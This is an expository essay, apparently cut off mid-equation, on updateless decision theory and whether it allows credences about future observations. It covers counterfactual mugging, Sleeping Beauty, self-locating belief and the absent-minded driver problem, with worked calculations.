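# Updateless Decision Theory and Credences About Future Sensory Input

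## How an updateless agent chooses

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Under standard theories, an agent uses its observations to narrow down which world it is in, then picks the best action given what it has learned. An updateless agent instead finds the plan that does best across all the worlds it started with, keeping each world's starting weight, and then takes the action that plan prescribes for what it has observed. Dai wanted to avoid the paradoxes that arise in standard theories. Many of these paradoxes involve predictors or copies of the agent. Cases with copies also involve self-locating belief, an older subject in philosophy that concerns what an agent should think about who, where or when it is.

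### Credence, updating and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. There are three possible worlds: the coin is fair and lands heads (credence 1/4), it is fair and lands tails (1/4), or it is two-headed and lands heads (1/2).

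The coin lands heads. Updating means setting the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and rescaling the rest so that they again add up to 1. Here the fair-and-tails world drops out, the other two add up to 3/4, and dividing each by 3/4 leaves a credence of 1/3 that the coin is fair and 2/3 that it is two-headed. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into a formula, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

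P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

With "two-headed" for H and "heads" for E, this gives 1 × 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3.

Utility measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let utility be money, and suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $90 if the coin is two-headed. Before the toss, the ticket is worth 1/2 × $90 = $45 on average, so buying it is a mistake. After heads, it is worth 2/3 × $90 = $60, so buying it yields an average profit of $10. After tails, it is worth nothing.

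### Dai's procedure of 2009

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the problem from the perspective of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and an input string of bits, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y, which is its decision. It can't choose Y by running S to see what comes out, because the question is what S should be.

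Dai first considers what follows if S, given input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that runs S on X as a component will get Y back, which affects the rest of that program's run. Other programs may contain no copy of S and still depend on its output, because they contain different code that always gives the same answer. The dependence can also be partial, as when a piece of code always returns just the first bit of S's output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who name Dai's theory as a forerunner of their own, compare this kind of dependence in *Functional Decision Theory* to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design and have no contact, but if both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

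Dai treats the universe as a program with S embedded somewhere in it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it works with a list of world-programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, the full record of how it runs, and the agent's utility function assigns a value to every combination of histories, with one history per program. Often what an agent wants in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in another. Dai notes that its preferences can then be described more simply, by giving each world-program its own utility function, multiplied by a fixed number called the world weight. Dai introduces this weight as a probability, though one can also read it as how much the agent cares about that world.

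The agent also needs beliefs about what its output would lead to. No real reasoner can trace every logical consequence of returning Y, so Dai assumes a subroutine called "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to those consequences, and leaves open how it works.

1. The agent receives input X.
2. For each output Y that it could return, it forms a probability distribution over the combined execution histories of P1, P2, P3 and the rest, on the supposition that S returns Y when given X.
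3. It multiplies the utility of each combination by its probability and adds up the results.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where E ranges over the possible combinations of histories, U is the utility function, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm answers X with Y. At no point does the agent strike a world-program off the list because it conflicts with X.

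Dai identifies two parts of the procedure as open problems: how to handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. The procedure is best taken as a specification of what an ideal agent would compute. It gives definite answers in simple cases, where the dependencies are obvious.

### Choosing a whole policy

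In 2010 Dai found a fault in this first version, now called UDT1. It picks the best reply to the input it has received without also choosing its replies to other inputs. The LessWrong entry on the theory gives an example of how this goes wrong. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

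The agent should take the $20. But if it sees heads and is confident that it would have answered $10 on tails, asking for $20 seems likely to get it nothing. If the agent treats its two answers as independent, it will choose $10 whenever it gives more than 2/3 probability to having said $10 on tails, since at 2/3 both answers have the same expected payoff (10 × 2/3 = 20 × 1/3). On tails it can reason the same way about heads, so expecting to answer $10 in either case gives it a reason to answer $10 in the other.

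Dai's revision, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a policy, which is a complete plan that assigns an action to every input the agent might receive. In the example there are four policies. Answering $10 on both results earns $10, answering $20 on both earns $20, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so the agent adopts the second. In McAllister's notation a policy is a function f from inputs to outputs, and its expected utility is

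EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is now the probability that the histories E come about if the agent implements f throughout. When each world has its own utility function, this comes to taking each world's weight, multiplying it by the utility to expect in that world from an agent that follows f, and adding up over worlds. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). As McAllister points out, the search for f* makes no use of any input, and an agent that remembers f* never has to do the calculation again. The input serves only to look up an entry in a plan that was already complete.

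### Reacting to evidence without updating

The agent's choices can still depend on evidence. In the ticket example, the three worlds keep their original weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The policy "buy on heads, decline on tails" loses $50 in the world where the fair coin lands heads, gains $40 in the world with the two-headed coin, and changes nothing in the world where the fair coin lands tails. Its expected utility is 1/4 × (−50) + 1/2 × 40 = $7.50. Buying on tails as well would subtract 1/4 × 50 = $12.50, and declining on both results would earn nothing. This policy is therefore the best one, and an agent that updates would make the same choices.

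The $7.50 is the earlier profit of $10 multiplied by 3/4, the probability of heads. Updating on heads divides the value of every possible reply to heads by 3/4. This cannot change which reply has the highest value, so the two calculations must agree on the best one.

Dai's general reason is that, when the agent receives X, some world-programs may neither run it on X nor depend on its reply to X in any other way. Those programs run identically whatever the agent answers, so it can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. In such cases the procedure reproduces ordinary Bayesian behaviour, which Dai also illustrates with predictions about balls drawn from an urn. However, what happens in a world where the agent never receives X may still depend on how it would have replied, and the agent has to keep such a world in the comparison.

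### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem with this feature. Omega, an honest being who can reliably predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, when Omega is asking for the $100.

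Dai turned the story into a short program in which heads is the result that leads to the request (in Nesov's telling it is tails) and the agent starts with a balance of $100. If Omega's predictions are perfect, the balances come out like this:

| Policy on seeing heads | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

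An updateless agent pays. After seeing heads, it still gives the tails world a weight of 1/2. Omega's prediction, and therefore the outcome in the tails world, depends on how the agent responds to heads. Nesov calculates that the expected gain from paying rather than refusing is $4,950.

Omega's predictions can be imperfect. Dai requires only that paying make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. Paying costs $100 in the heads world and raises the chance of receiving $10,000 in an equally weighted tails world, so it is the better policy if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

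An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay. It now gives the tails world a probability of zero, so it compares only ending with $0 and ending with $100. Omega can foresee this refusal, so the agent gets no reward on tails and ends up with $100 however the coin falls. Before the toss, the same agent would have seen the value of a binding contract to pay. The LessWrong entry describes this conflict between earlier and later preferences as dynamic inconsistency, and says it affects both leading theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it.

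Nesov asked readers whether refusing to pay is a mistake, and they disagreed. Some commenters argued for keeping the money because the coin has landed, there will be no second round, and the $10,000 is out of reach whatever one does. Others replied that anyone who would want, in advance, to be the sort of person who pays should pay when the time comes. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether to act on the weights from before the toss or the probabilities after it.

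The starting weights must also cover possibilities the story doesn't mention. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a rival being who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets the rival with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't ignore the rival just because Omega turned up, since that would be updating. It pays because it gave enough weight to worlds with Omega from the beginning.

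### Instances and where one is among them

Omega might make its prediction by running the agent's own code on the input "heads". In that case the same computation, on the same input, takes place in both worlds: in the heads world inside the agent, and in the tails world inside Omega's simulation. Each such place, in one world, where the agent's decision procedure runs on a given input is an instance. A single reply settles what happens at all of them. (If Omega gets its answer some other way, say by a proof about the code, the tails world contains no instance, but the reward there depends on the reply just as much.)

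A location credence is an agent's degree of belief about which instance it is, among those with the same present input. Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating or indexical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates them with David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world, but don't know which of the two they are. These credences can change a decision. Even an agent that updates on seeing "heads" has a reason to pay if it thinks it may well be the simulation and cares about the person outside who would receive the $10,000.

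Two rules for forming these credences dominate the literature, and the usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. The question is what she should believe about the coin when she wakes.

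The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each world's probability unchanged and divides it equally among the observers in that world. Beauty therefore assigns 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings. Applying SSA requires choosing a reference class, the set of those who count as observers, which here is all of Beauty's awakenings.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights a world's probability by the number of instances in it that share one's input. The tails world has two and the heads world has one, so each of the three possible awakenings gets probability 1/3, and so does heads. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) defines SIA this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name for a separate principle, which gives Armstrong's rule when combined with SSA.

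An agent using UDT1.1 can choose without either rule. Beauty's input is the same at every awakening, so a policy assigns the same action to all of them. She evaluates the policy by adding up that action's consequences in the heads world and the tails world, with each world weighted by 1/2.

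## Why the agent seems to have no beliefs about what it will see next

Beauty can settle what to do at every awakening without deciding how likely it is that today is Monday. But suppose the experimenters will tell her the day a minute after she wakes, and she wonders how likely she is to hear "Monday". Her answer would be a next-observation credence, which is a degree of belief about what one will observe later, given one's present input. The forum literature calls this anticipation. Both of the usual rules give her such a credence. SSA gives Monday 3/4 (1/2 for heads plus 1/4 for the first tails awakening), and SIA gives it 2/3. UDT1.1 gives her an action but no credence about what she will hear.

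### An example with two colours

An agent has received input X and gives weight to two worlds. World A has weight 0.9 and contains one instance of X, followed by a red light. World B has weight 0.1 and contains nine instances of X, each followed by a blue light. How strongly should the agent expect red?

The agent can count by worlds. X occurs in both worlds, so receiving it rules out neither, and the agent keeps 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. SSA gives this result if the reference class contains only those who receive X. The agent can instead count by instances, as SIA does, and multiply each world's probability by the number of instances of X in it. World A then gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and world B gets 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so each has probability 0.5 after rescaling.

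| | Counting by worlds | Counting by instances |
|---|---|---|
| The instance in A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Each of the nine instances in B | about 0.011 | about 0.056 |
| Red next | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Blue next | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A wider reference class changes the SSA figure again. If world A has 99 more people, all with inputs other than X, and they count as observers, SSA divides A's 0.9 among a hundred people. The one who receives X gets 0.009, while B's 0.1 stays with its nine. The probability of red falls to 0.009 ÷ 0.109, or about 0.08. Counting by instances still gives 0.5, because none of the added people receives X.

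An updateless agent that has to act on X compares policies by the sum

0.9 × U(A) + 0.1 × U(B)

where U(A) is the utility to expect in world A if the agent answers X in a certain way, and U(B) is the utility to expect in world B if all nine instances give that answer. How much worse nine bad outcomes are than one is a matter for the utility function. The figure 0.5 appears nowhere in this calculation. The figure 0.9 does appear, but as the weight of world A and not as a credence in red, and the difference shows once the light comes on. An agent that sees blue goes on multiplying U(A) by 0.9, although nobody in A ever sees blue. As a belief about its own situation this would be absurd. As a weight it does no harm, because no reply to blue changes anything in A, and the term is the same for every policy.

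### Three questions that are easy to run together

"What should I expect to see?" can mean at least three things. Someone may be asking what they observe at all, before taking any input as given. The answer would be an unconditional expectation, a degree of belief that compares X with every other input that occurs in any world and might explain why they see X in the first place. Someone who takes X as given may instead be asking which of the ten instances they are, which calls for a location credence, or whether the light will be red or blue.

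In the example, anyone who knew which instance they were would also know which colour they would see next, because each instance has exactly one continuation. This no longer holds if the agent is copied. Suppose that someone duplicates the agent in world A just after it receives X, then shows red to one copy and green to the other. Even if the agent is certain it was the instance in A, it cannot infer which colour it will see. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) starts from a case like this, where it seems natural to expect each colour with probability 1/2, though the post then shows that this answer quickly leads to problems.

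Dai also treats the unconditional question separately. He has a tentative answer to it, but says he is still confused about what to expect next given what one sees now.

### The argument in steps

The ordinary calculation of a next-observation credence multiplies three factors and adds up the products over every world w and every instance i in it:

P(red next | X) = Σ P(w | X) × P(i | w, X) × N(red | i)

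P(w | X) is the probability of world w after the agent updates on X. P(i | w, X) is the share of that probability assigned to instance i. N(red | i) is the degree to which red counts as what instance i observes next. In the original example, it is 1 for the instance in A and 0 for the nine in B. The argument that the updateless agent has no beliefs about what it will see next is based on the claim that it has none of these factors.

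1. To have a next-observation credence, an agent needs (a) world probabilities revised by its present input, (b) a division of each world's probability among the instances with that input, and (c) a rule for which later observations count as its own.
2. UDT does not revise world weights in response to an input.
3. UDT does not divide a world's weight among the instances in it.
4. UDT has no rule that makes certain later observations the agent's own.
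5. An agent that follows UDT has no credences beyond those the theory uses.
6. Therefore such an agent has no next-observation credence.

The opening premise is slightly too strong. If a bell rings after all ten instances of X, across both worlds, then every way of revising and dividing the weights gives the bell a credence of 1, so the agent can be sure of the bell without choosing one. It needs the first two ingredients only when different instances of X have different futures.

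UDT by definition leaves the agent's weights on worlds unchanged, but the agent can still calculate revised probabilities from them. In the earlier ticket example, an updateless agent that sees heads can divide its weights by 3/4 and get the usual credence of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. No world in that example contains more than one instance of the same input, so there is only one obvious way to rescale the weights, and no world's weight has to be split among instances. As long as nobody copies the agent later, it is also clear which future belongs to which instance. In such a setting, an updateless agent can use its weights to work out ordinary expectations about what it will see next.

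Rescaling can give more than one answer when worlds contain different numbers of instances. In the colour example, one can rescale by the total weight of worlds that contain X, which gives red 0.9, or by the total after counting instances, which gives 0.5. UDT doesn't require either total, so it gives no reason to prefer one. How often this matters depends partly on how big the world is. Yudkowsky considers a universe large enough to hold at least one copy of anything, where everyone's input occurs more than once.

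UDT doesn't require the agent to know where its instances are. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2010), pointed out that in counterfactual mugging it makes no difference to UDT whether Omega's prediction comes from a simulation of the agent, which would be an instance of it, or from another computation that provably gives the same answer, which would not.

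So the agent can't get credences about its location by counting the places where its decision matters, since these aren't necessarily the places where it might be. It does need a belief about how its decision is linked to other decisions. Armstrong calls such beliefs "self-confirming linkings" because the link is real if the agents believe in it. In the colour example, the relevant belief is that all ten instances respond to X in the same way, which leaves open which of the ten places the agent occupies.

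The agent does make predictions. Its mathematical intuition assigns probabilities to whole execution histories, which include whatever each instance receives after X. It knows that red follows X in A and that blue follows X in B. One participant in the 2009 discussion asked whether anticipation isn't vital to any agent that wants to steer the future. Such an agent does need impersonal forecasts like these, and UDT makes them.

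An input includes memories, so one could add a rule to the theory that counts a later input as one's own if it contains a memory of X. Without that rule, a policy simply lists "X" and "red after X" as separate inputs, and the agent picks its replies to both for their joint effect, whether or not the same person receives them. Nor would the rule settle every case. If Omega simulates the agent on the input "heads" and switches the simulation off as soon as it has the reply, no later input contains a memory of that moment. This leaves open whether an agent that sees "heads" should give some credence to seeing nothing further, but the agent can decide to pay without answering that question.

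The weakest premise is that the agent has no credences beyond those the theory uses. UDT is a theory of choice, and an agent that follows it may have opinions that never affect its choices. In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested that an updateless agent might run extra computations to produce the experience of anticipation and continuity. It could, for instance, calculate 0.5 and anticipate red and blue equally. But it could also calculate 0.9 or 0.08 and act in exactly the same way.

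People disagree about whether the missing credence matters. A comment addressed to Katja Grace under *On the Anthropic Trilemma* argues that without a decision theory nothing constrains this kind of reasoning, and that one might as well believe anything that has no effect on one's actions. On this view, beliefs should "pay rent in decision making". The phrase adapts Yudkowsky's earlier advice that beliefs should pay rent in anticipated experiences, but it replaces anticipated experience, the thing in dispute, with decision making. Anyone who accepts the new standard will see the missing credence as no loss. Without that standard, the argument still supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws, which is that where instances have different futures, UDT gives the agent no grounds for one credence about its next observation over another.

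### The exchange of September 2009

The dispute over this began in the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, which Yudkowsky published soon after Dai proposed UDT. The post asks what a person should expect to experience if minds can be copied and merged, and describes a scheme for winning a lottery by copying oneself. Dai replied that he had been thinking about such questions since 1997. He had first tried at length to make probabilities of future experience work, but concluded that they should play no role in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves. He did not think switching to UDT fully solved the problem, because people state many of their preferences in terms of what they anticipate, and he saw no obvious way to translate these preferences into UDT's terms.

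Yudkowsky had a different reason for not switching. He objected that UDT's algorithm can't serve as advice about what to believe, because it never updates and even keeps weight on logical impossibilities after the agent knows they are impossible. He wrote that people can use it to decide what to do, but not to work out what to expect to see next.

Dai asked why this lack of anticipation should rule the theory out, especially for someone who wanted a decision theory mainly to program a friendly AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Such an AI, he argued, would know what to do even if it anticipated nothing. Yudkowsky answered, "Because I care about what I see next." The AI would therefore have to care about that too, or about whatever he ought to care about instead.

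Yudkowsky and Dai disagreed about what anticipation is. Yudkowsky thought that some rule determines what a person sees next, regardless of what the person cares about. Someone who decides to care only about future selves who win the lottery will almost certainly still wake up to losing numbers. If so, UDT leaves out something about the world. Dai thought that anticipation was an evolved adaptation that would become harmful once copying and merging became possible. Another commenter grouped it with excitement and fear, as part of human experience but not a useful concept for decision theory. On either of the last two views, UDT leaves out only something about human psychology. The lottery example doesn't quite settle the disagreement, because Dai could agree that nearly all the future selves see losing numbers but deny that there is any further fact about which of them one will be.

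#### Weight on impossibilities

Yudkowsky made a separate complaint at the same time, about logical impossibilities. An agent that starts out unsure of some mathematics gives weight to possibilities that later prove contradictory. If it never revises its weights, he argued, it goes on assigning measure to 2 + 2 = 5, which he will never see happen. Dai replied that this was not his conception of UDT, though it might be Nesov's. In Dai's view, an agent should update on its own computations, so it drops every alternative to 2 + 2 = 4 once it has worked out the sum, but it should not update on outside input such as seeing red.

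Dealing with the impossible worlds does not supply the missing credence. Worlds A and B are both consistent, and the agent can do all the arithmetic about them in a few seconds, but it still has no reason to choose a credence of 0.9 over 0.5.

Updating on one's own computations also causes a problem, which Dai described thirteen years later in a comment under cousin_it's post. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box, which certainly contains $1,000. The agent has enough computing power to simulate Omega. Once it has computed the prediction and updated on it, it treats the content of the closed box as fixed, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. Omega can foresee this even with less computing power than the agent, by reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes whatever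 the prediction is, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent could apparently avoid this by not updating on logical facts either. Dai considers it an open question how to do that without creating other problems, and an agent that managed it would again be giving weight to things it knows to be impossible.

#### Nesov's answer and Dai's further claim

Nesov tried to show that Yudkowsky was asking the wrong thing of the theory. He wrote that the world should use UDT, not you. He was distinguishing a strategy, which covers every eventuality, from a play, the sequence of moves that actually occurs. An AI could use UDT to choose a strategy, and people would be part of the resulting play. The AI could then look at a person's past and future from outside and make sure that the future followed from the past in a way that was good for that person, including in what the person anticipated, regardless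 of what the AI anticipated for itself. Dai found this hard to follow and didn't see how it met the objection. Nesov's answer does explain why an AI might manage without anticipation. But an AI that has to arrange a good future for someone about to see red or blue still needs to know what that person has reason to expect, and Nesov doesn't explain how it would know.

Dai took the objection further than Yudkowsky had. He pointed out that UDT lacks credences about the agent's location as well as about its next observation, and it seemed fairly obvious to him that an agent without location credences can't have next-observation credences. He supported this with the case of a forgetful driver who chooses at an intersection without knowing which one it is, and then sees a sign that identifies it. The driver's credence about what the sign will show should equal the driver's credence about where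 they are now. The coloured light works like the sign. An agent that sees red learns that it was the instance in A, so an agent with a definite credence in seeing red would already have a definite credence about its location. The inference requires the next observation to differ between instances, and the bell in the earlier variation does not.

Dai invited others to find what he might have missed or to give a conclusive argument that such probabilities can't work. When someone asked him about the problem twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on it.

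### Whether there is a fact about which copy one is

UDT's lack of location credences would not be a fault if there were no facts about location for them to describe. cousin_it comes close to saying there are none when he asks whether Beauty can meaningfully wonder if it is Monday or Tuesday. He concedes that there is a fact about what day it is, but he presents Dai's bold idea as being that one can act as if there were none. Until Beauty learns the day, she is to think of it as both: "You're all your copies at once." This is advice about how to act, so it is compatible with there being a fact about the day that Beauty doesn't know and doesn't need.

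Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, goes further and holds that if two identical copies of a person are in identical rooms, there is no real question about which one the person is. Someone who knew every physical fact about the situation would have nothing more to learn about which copy is "you". The word refers to both until they observe different things. Soares calls this one of his most confident guesses in the area, but limits it to copies of the whole person. Two people who work through the same simple calculation share a small part of their decision-making but are still different people.

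If Soares is right, UDT lacks ingredient (b) because nobody could supply it. The nine instances in world B are one person in nine places, so there is no fact about which instance that person is, and dividing 0.1 among them is meaningless. The colour of the next light doesn't depend on that division, though, because all nine see blue. If only one of the two worlds is real, the next colour depends on which one it is, and there is a fact about that. The disagreement between 0.9 and 0.5 is about ingredient (a), how receiving X should change the probabilities of the worlds, which Soares's argument about identical rooms doesn't address. But if both worlds are real, as Dai's list of world-programs allows, the person who receives X is in both, so there is no fact about which world they are in either.

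Dai infers that an agent with no credence about its location has none about its next observation, but this inference could fail. Soares compares being in two rooms with waiting to look at a quantum coin, on the view that both results occur and the observer splits into one who sees heads and one who sees tails. He argues that before the split it makes no sense to ask which of the two one is, even if the coin is 99.99999% biased towards heads. But it does make sense to ask to what degree one becomes each of them. A next-observation credence could be a degree of this sort, with no location credence behind it. Quantum mechanics gives the degrees for the coin, but no known physical law gives them for one instance in A and nine in B.

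## The absent-minded driver and credences that depend on one's own choice

In the two-colour example, world A contains one instance and world B contains nine, whatever the agent does. In other cases, the agent's policy affects how often its input occurs, so what it should believe about its location depends on what it decides to do. The standard case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

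### Two exits that look alike

A driver in a bar is planning the trip home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver knows that, at an exit, they won't remember whether they have already passed one. The driver therefore receives the same input at both exits, and can receive it twice in one trip.

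Suppose first that the driver can't randomise. Leaving at every exit earns 0 and continuing at every exit earns 1, so the best plan is to continue. But a driver who follows this plan passes both exits, and on reaching one has no reason to think it is the first rather than the second. Leaving now therefore seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 from continuing. If the driver then reflects that the same reasoning would have made them leave at any earlier exit, they must conclude that they are at the first exit, where leaving earns 0, the lowest payoff.

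Now let the driver toss a biased coin at each exit and continue with probability p. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending up at the motel is p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which earns 4/3 on average. Randomising helps because the driver may then act differently at the two exits. Piccione and Rubinstein show, following a result from 1957, that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only when an agent may meet the same input twice on one path.

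### Planning again at the exit

Over many trips, a driver with this plan meets the first exit every time and the second exit on two trips out of three, so three out of every five exits they meet are first exits. Counting by instances, as SIA does, therefore gives a driver who arrives at an exit a location credence of 1/(1 + p) = 3/5 for the first exit.

Suppose the driver holds this credence fixed and asks which probability of continuing, q, would be best from now on. At the first exit q is worth 4q − 3q², as it was in the bar. At the second it is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. The total is

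3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 8/5 + 6q/5 − 9q²/5

which is highest at q = 1/3. The old plan now seems to be worth 8/5 and the new one 9/5. Yet a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 earns V(1/3) = 1, which is less than the original 4/3. The driver has learned nothing that could justify the change, having known all along that they would reach an exit.

The driver would revise the new plan too. A driver who continues one time in three has credence 3/4 of being at the first exit, and repeating the calculation with that number gives q = 1/2. In general, a driver who arrives with plan p wants to switch to 2/3 − p/2. The two are equal only at p = 4/9, so this is the only plan the driver would not want to revise on reaching an exit, even though it is worse than the plan from the bar.

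Perhaps the mistake is to hold the credence fixed while the plan varies. If the credence is 1/(1 + q) for whichever q the driver is considering, the value becomes

(8q − 6q²)/(1 + q)

which is highest at about q = 0.53. This isn't the best plan either, and a commenter on LessWrong explained why. The numerator is exactly twice V(q), because every trip with a payoff above zero passes two exits and the formula counts the payoff at each of them. The denominator is the average number of exits per trip. The formula therefore gives the average payoff per exit, but the driver wants the highest average per trip.

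| Probability of continuing | Credence in being at the first exit | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4/9 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.28 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Changing only the present choice

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do at that exit. The driver knows that the same reasoning takes place at the other exit, but can't control the action there and so should treat it as given.

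Let p be the probability of continuing at the other exit and q the probability of continuing at this one. At the first exit, q is worth q(4 − 3p), since the driver gets something only by continuing and then acts on p. At the second it is worth 4 − 3q. With credences of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), the total is

[q(4 − 3p) + p(4 − 3q)]/(1 + p) = [4p + q(4 − 6p)]/(1 + p)

*The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) derives the same formula. If p is below 2/3, the driver does best to continue for certain, and if p is above 2/3, to leave for certain. At p = 2/3 the term with q vanishes and every choice is worth 8/5. The driver then has credence 3/5 in being at the first exit and 2/5 in being at the second. Leaving is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 on average at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also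 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. A driver who expects to follow the original plan at the other exit therefore has no reason to depart from it at this one.

The factor 4 − 6p is also the slope of V(p), because a small change of plan alters what the driver does at each exit, and the location credences weight the two effects by how often the driver reaches each exit. The best plan therefore always passes this test in problems of this kind. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, constructs a counterexample, but only by dropping the assumption that situations fall into separate groups, with the agent unable to tell apart the situations within a group.

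Inferior plans can pass too. Suppose that leaving at the first exit paid 1, leaving at the second paid 0 and driving past both paid 2. Always continuing would be best. But a driver who expects to leave at every exit must be at the first one, where leaving pays 1 and continuing leads to the second exit, where they will leave for 0. So this driver has no reason to change plans either. In the original problem without a coin, neither plan passes, because the driver prefers to leave if they expect to continue at the other exit, and to continue if they expect to leave there.

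The method also needs the right location credence. Counting by trips, as SSA does, keeps a credence of 1/3 for a trip with one exit and divides the other 2/3 equally between the two exits of a longer trip, so the driver's credence in being at the first exit is 2/3. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver abandons the plan. Schwarz shows that this credence works with a different method. If the driver assumes that the probability they choose will govern both exits, and counts by trips throughout, the value at the exit is 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar. His later *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) combines each way of counting with both causal and evidential decision theory and gets four different solutions. One therefore can't infer the correct credence from the correct decision without first settling which decision theory the driver uses.

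In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that holding the other choice fixed is plausible but see no reason to treat it as the only correct approach. Aumann and his co-authors had compared controlling the choice at the other exit to wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" could persuade a driver that changing the present action is no evidence about a later action in identical circumstances. An updateless agent agrees with them here, because a single decision settles what happens at both exits. It still arrives at 2/3, because it compares whole trips, as the driver did in the bar.

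### Dai's case against location credences

Dai took up the problem in September 2009, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He wrote the trip as a world-program that runs the agent's algorithm at each exit and gives it a random string so that it can randomise. Without estimating which exit it is at, the algorithm averages the final payoff over all possible strings and calculates that it should return "exit" for one third of them. The driver's poor memory alone links the two choices, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Absent-Minded Driver* points out, so the problem needs no predictor like Omega.

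Dai wondered why Aumann and his co-authors had not simply told the driver to remember the plan or work it out again at each exit. Their test is more complicated, permits some inferior plans and gives no answer when the driver can't randomise. One of his guesses was that the simple solution ignores the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively should matter. A participant in the discussion admitted to being somewhat dissatisfied for this reason, saying that UDT works here but that an account of the driver seems incomplete if it leaves out where they might be.

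Dai had already offered an argument against location credences in general. Expected utility theory relies on the axiom of independence. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. The axiom is reasonable when p is the probability that a coin lands heads, because A and C never both happen. It is less reasonable when p is the probability of being in one place rather than another, because both places may exist in the same world and what happens in one can affect the value of what happens in the other. For example, continuing at the first exit is worth 4 to the driver if they leave at the second and 1 if they don't.

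Piccione and Rubinstein raise a related difficulty. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, an agent assigns probabilities to states that must not depend on what the agent does, but the driver can be at the second exit only if he continued at the first.

Dai remarked that apparently nobody except perhaps Nesov liked his argument. It does show that an agent can't treat its possible locations like the two sides of a coin and expect the usual formula to work. That falls short of showing that location credences don't exist, or even that they are useless in decisions. Aumann and his co-authors use them and keep the best plan. A commenter under Dai's post described another method, from the economist Uzi Segal, which treats continuing at the first exit as a return to the present predicament. If the predicament is worth W to a driver who continues two times out of three, then

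W = 3/5 × 2/3 × W + 2/5 × 2

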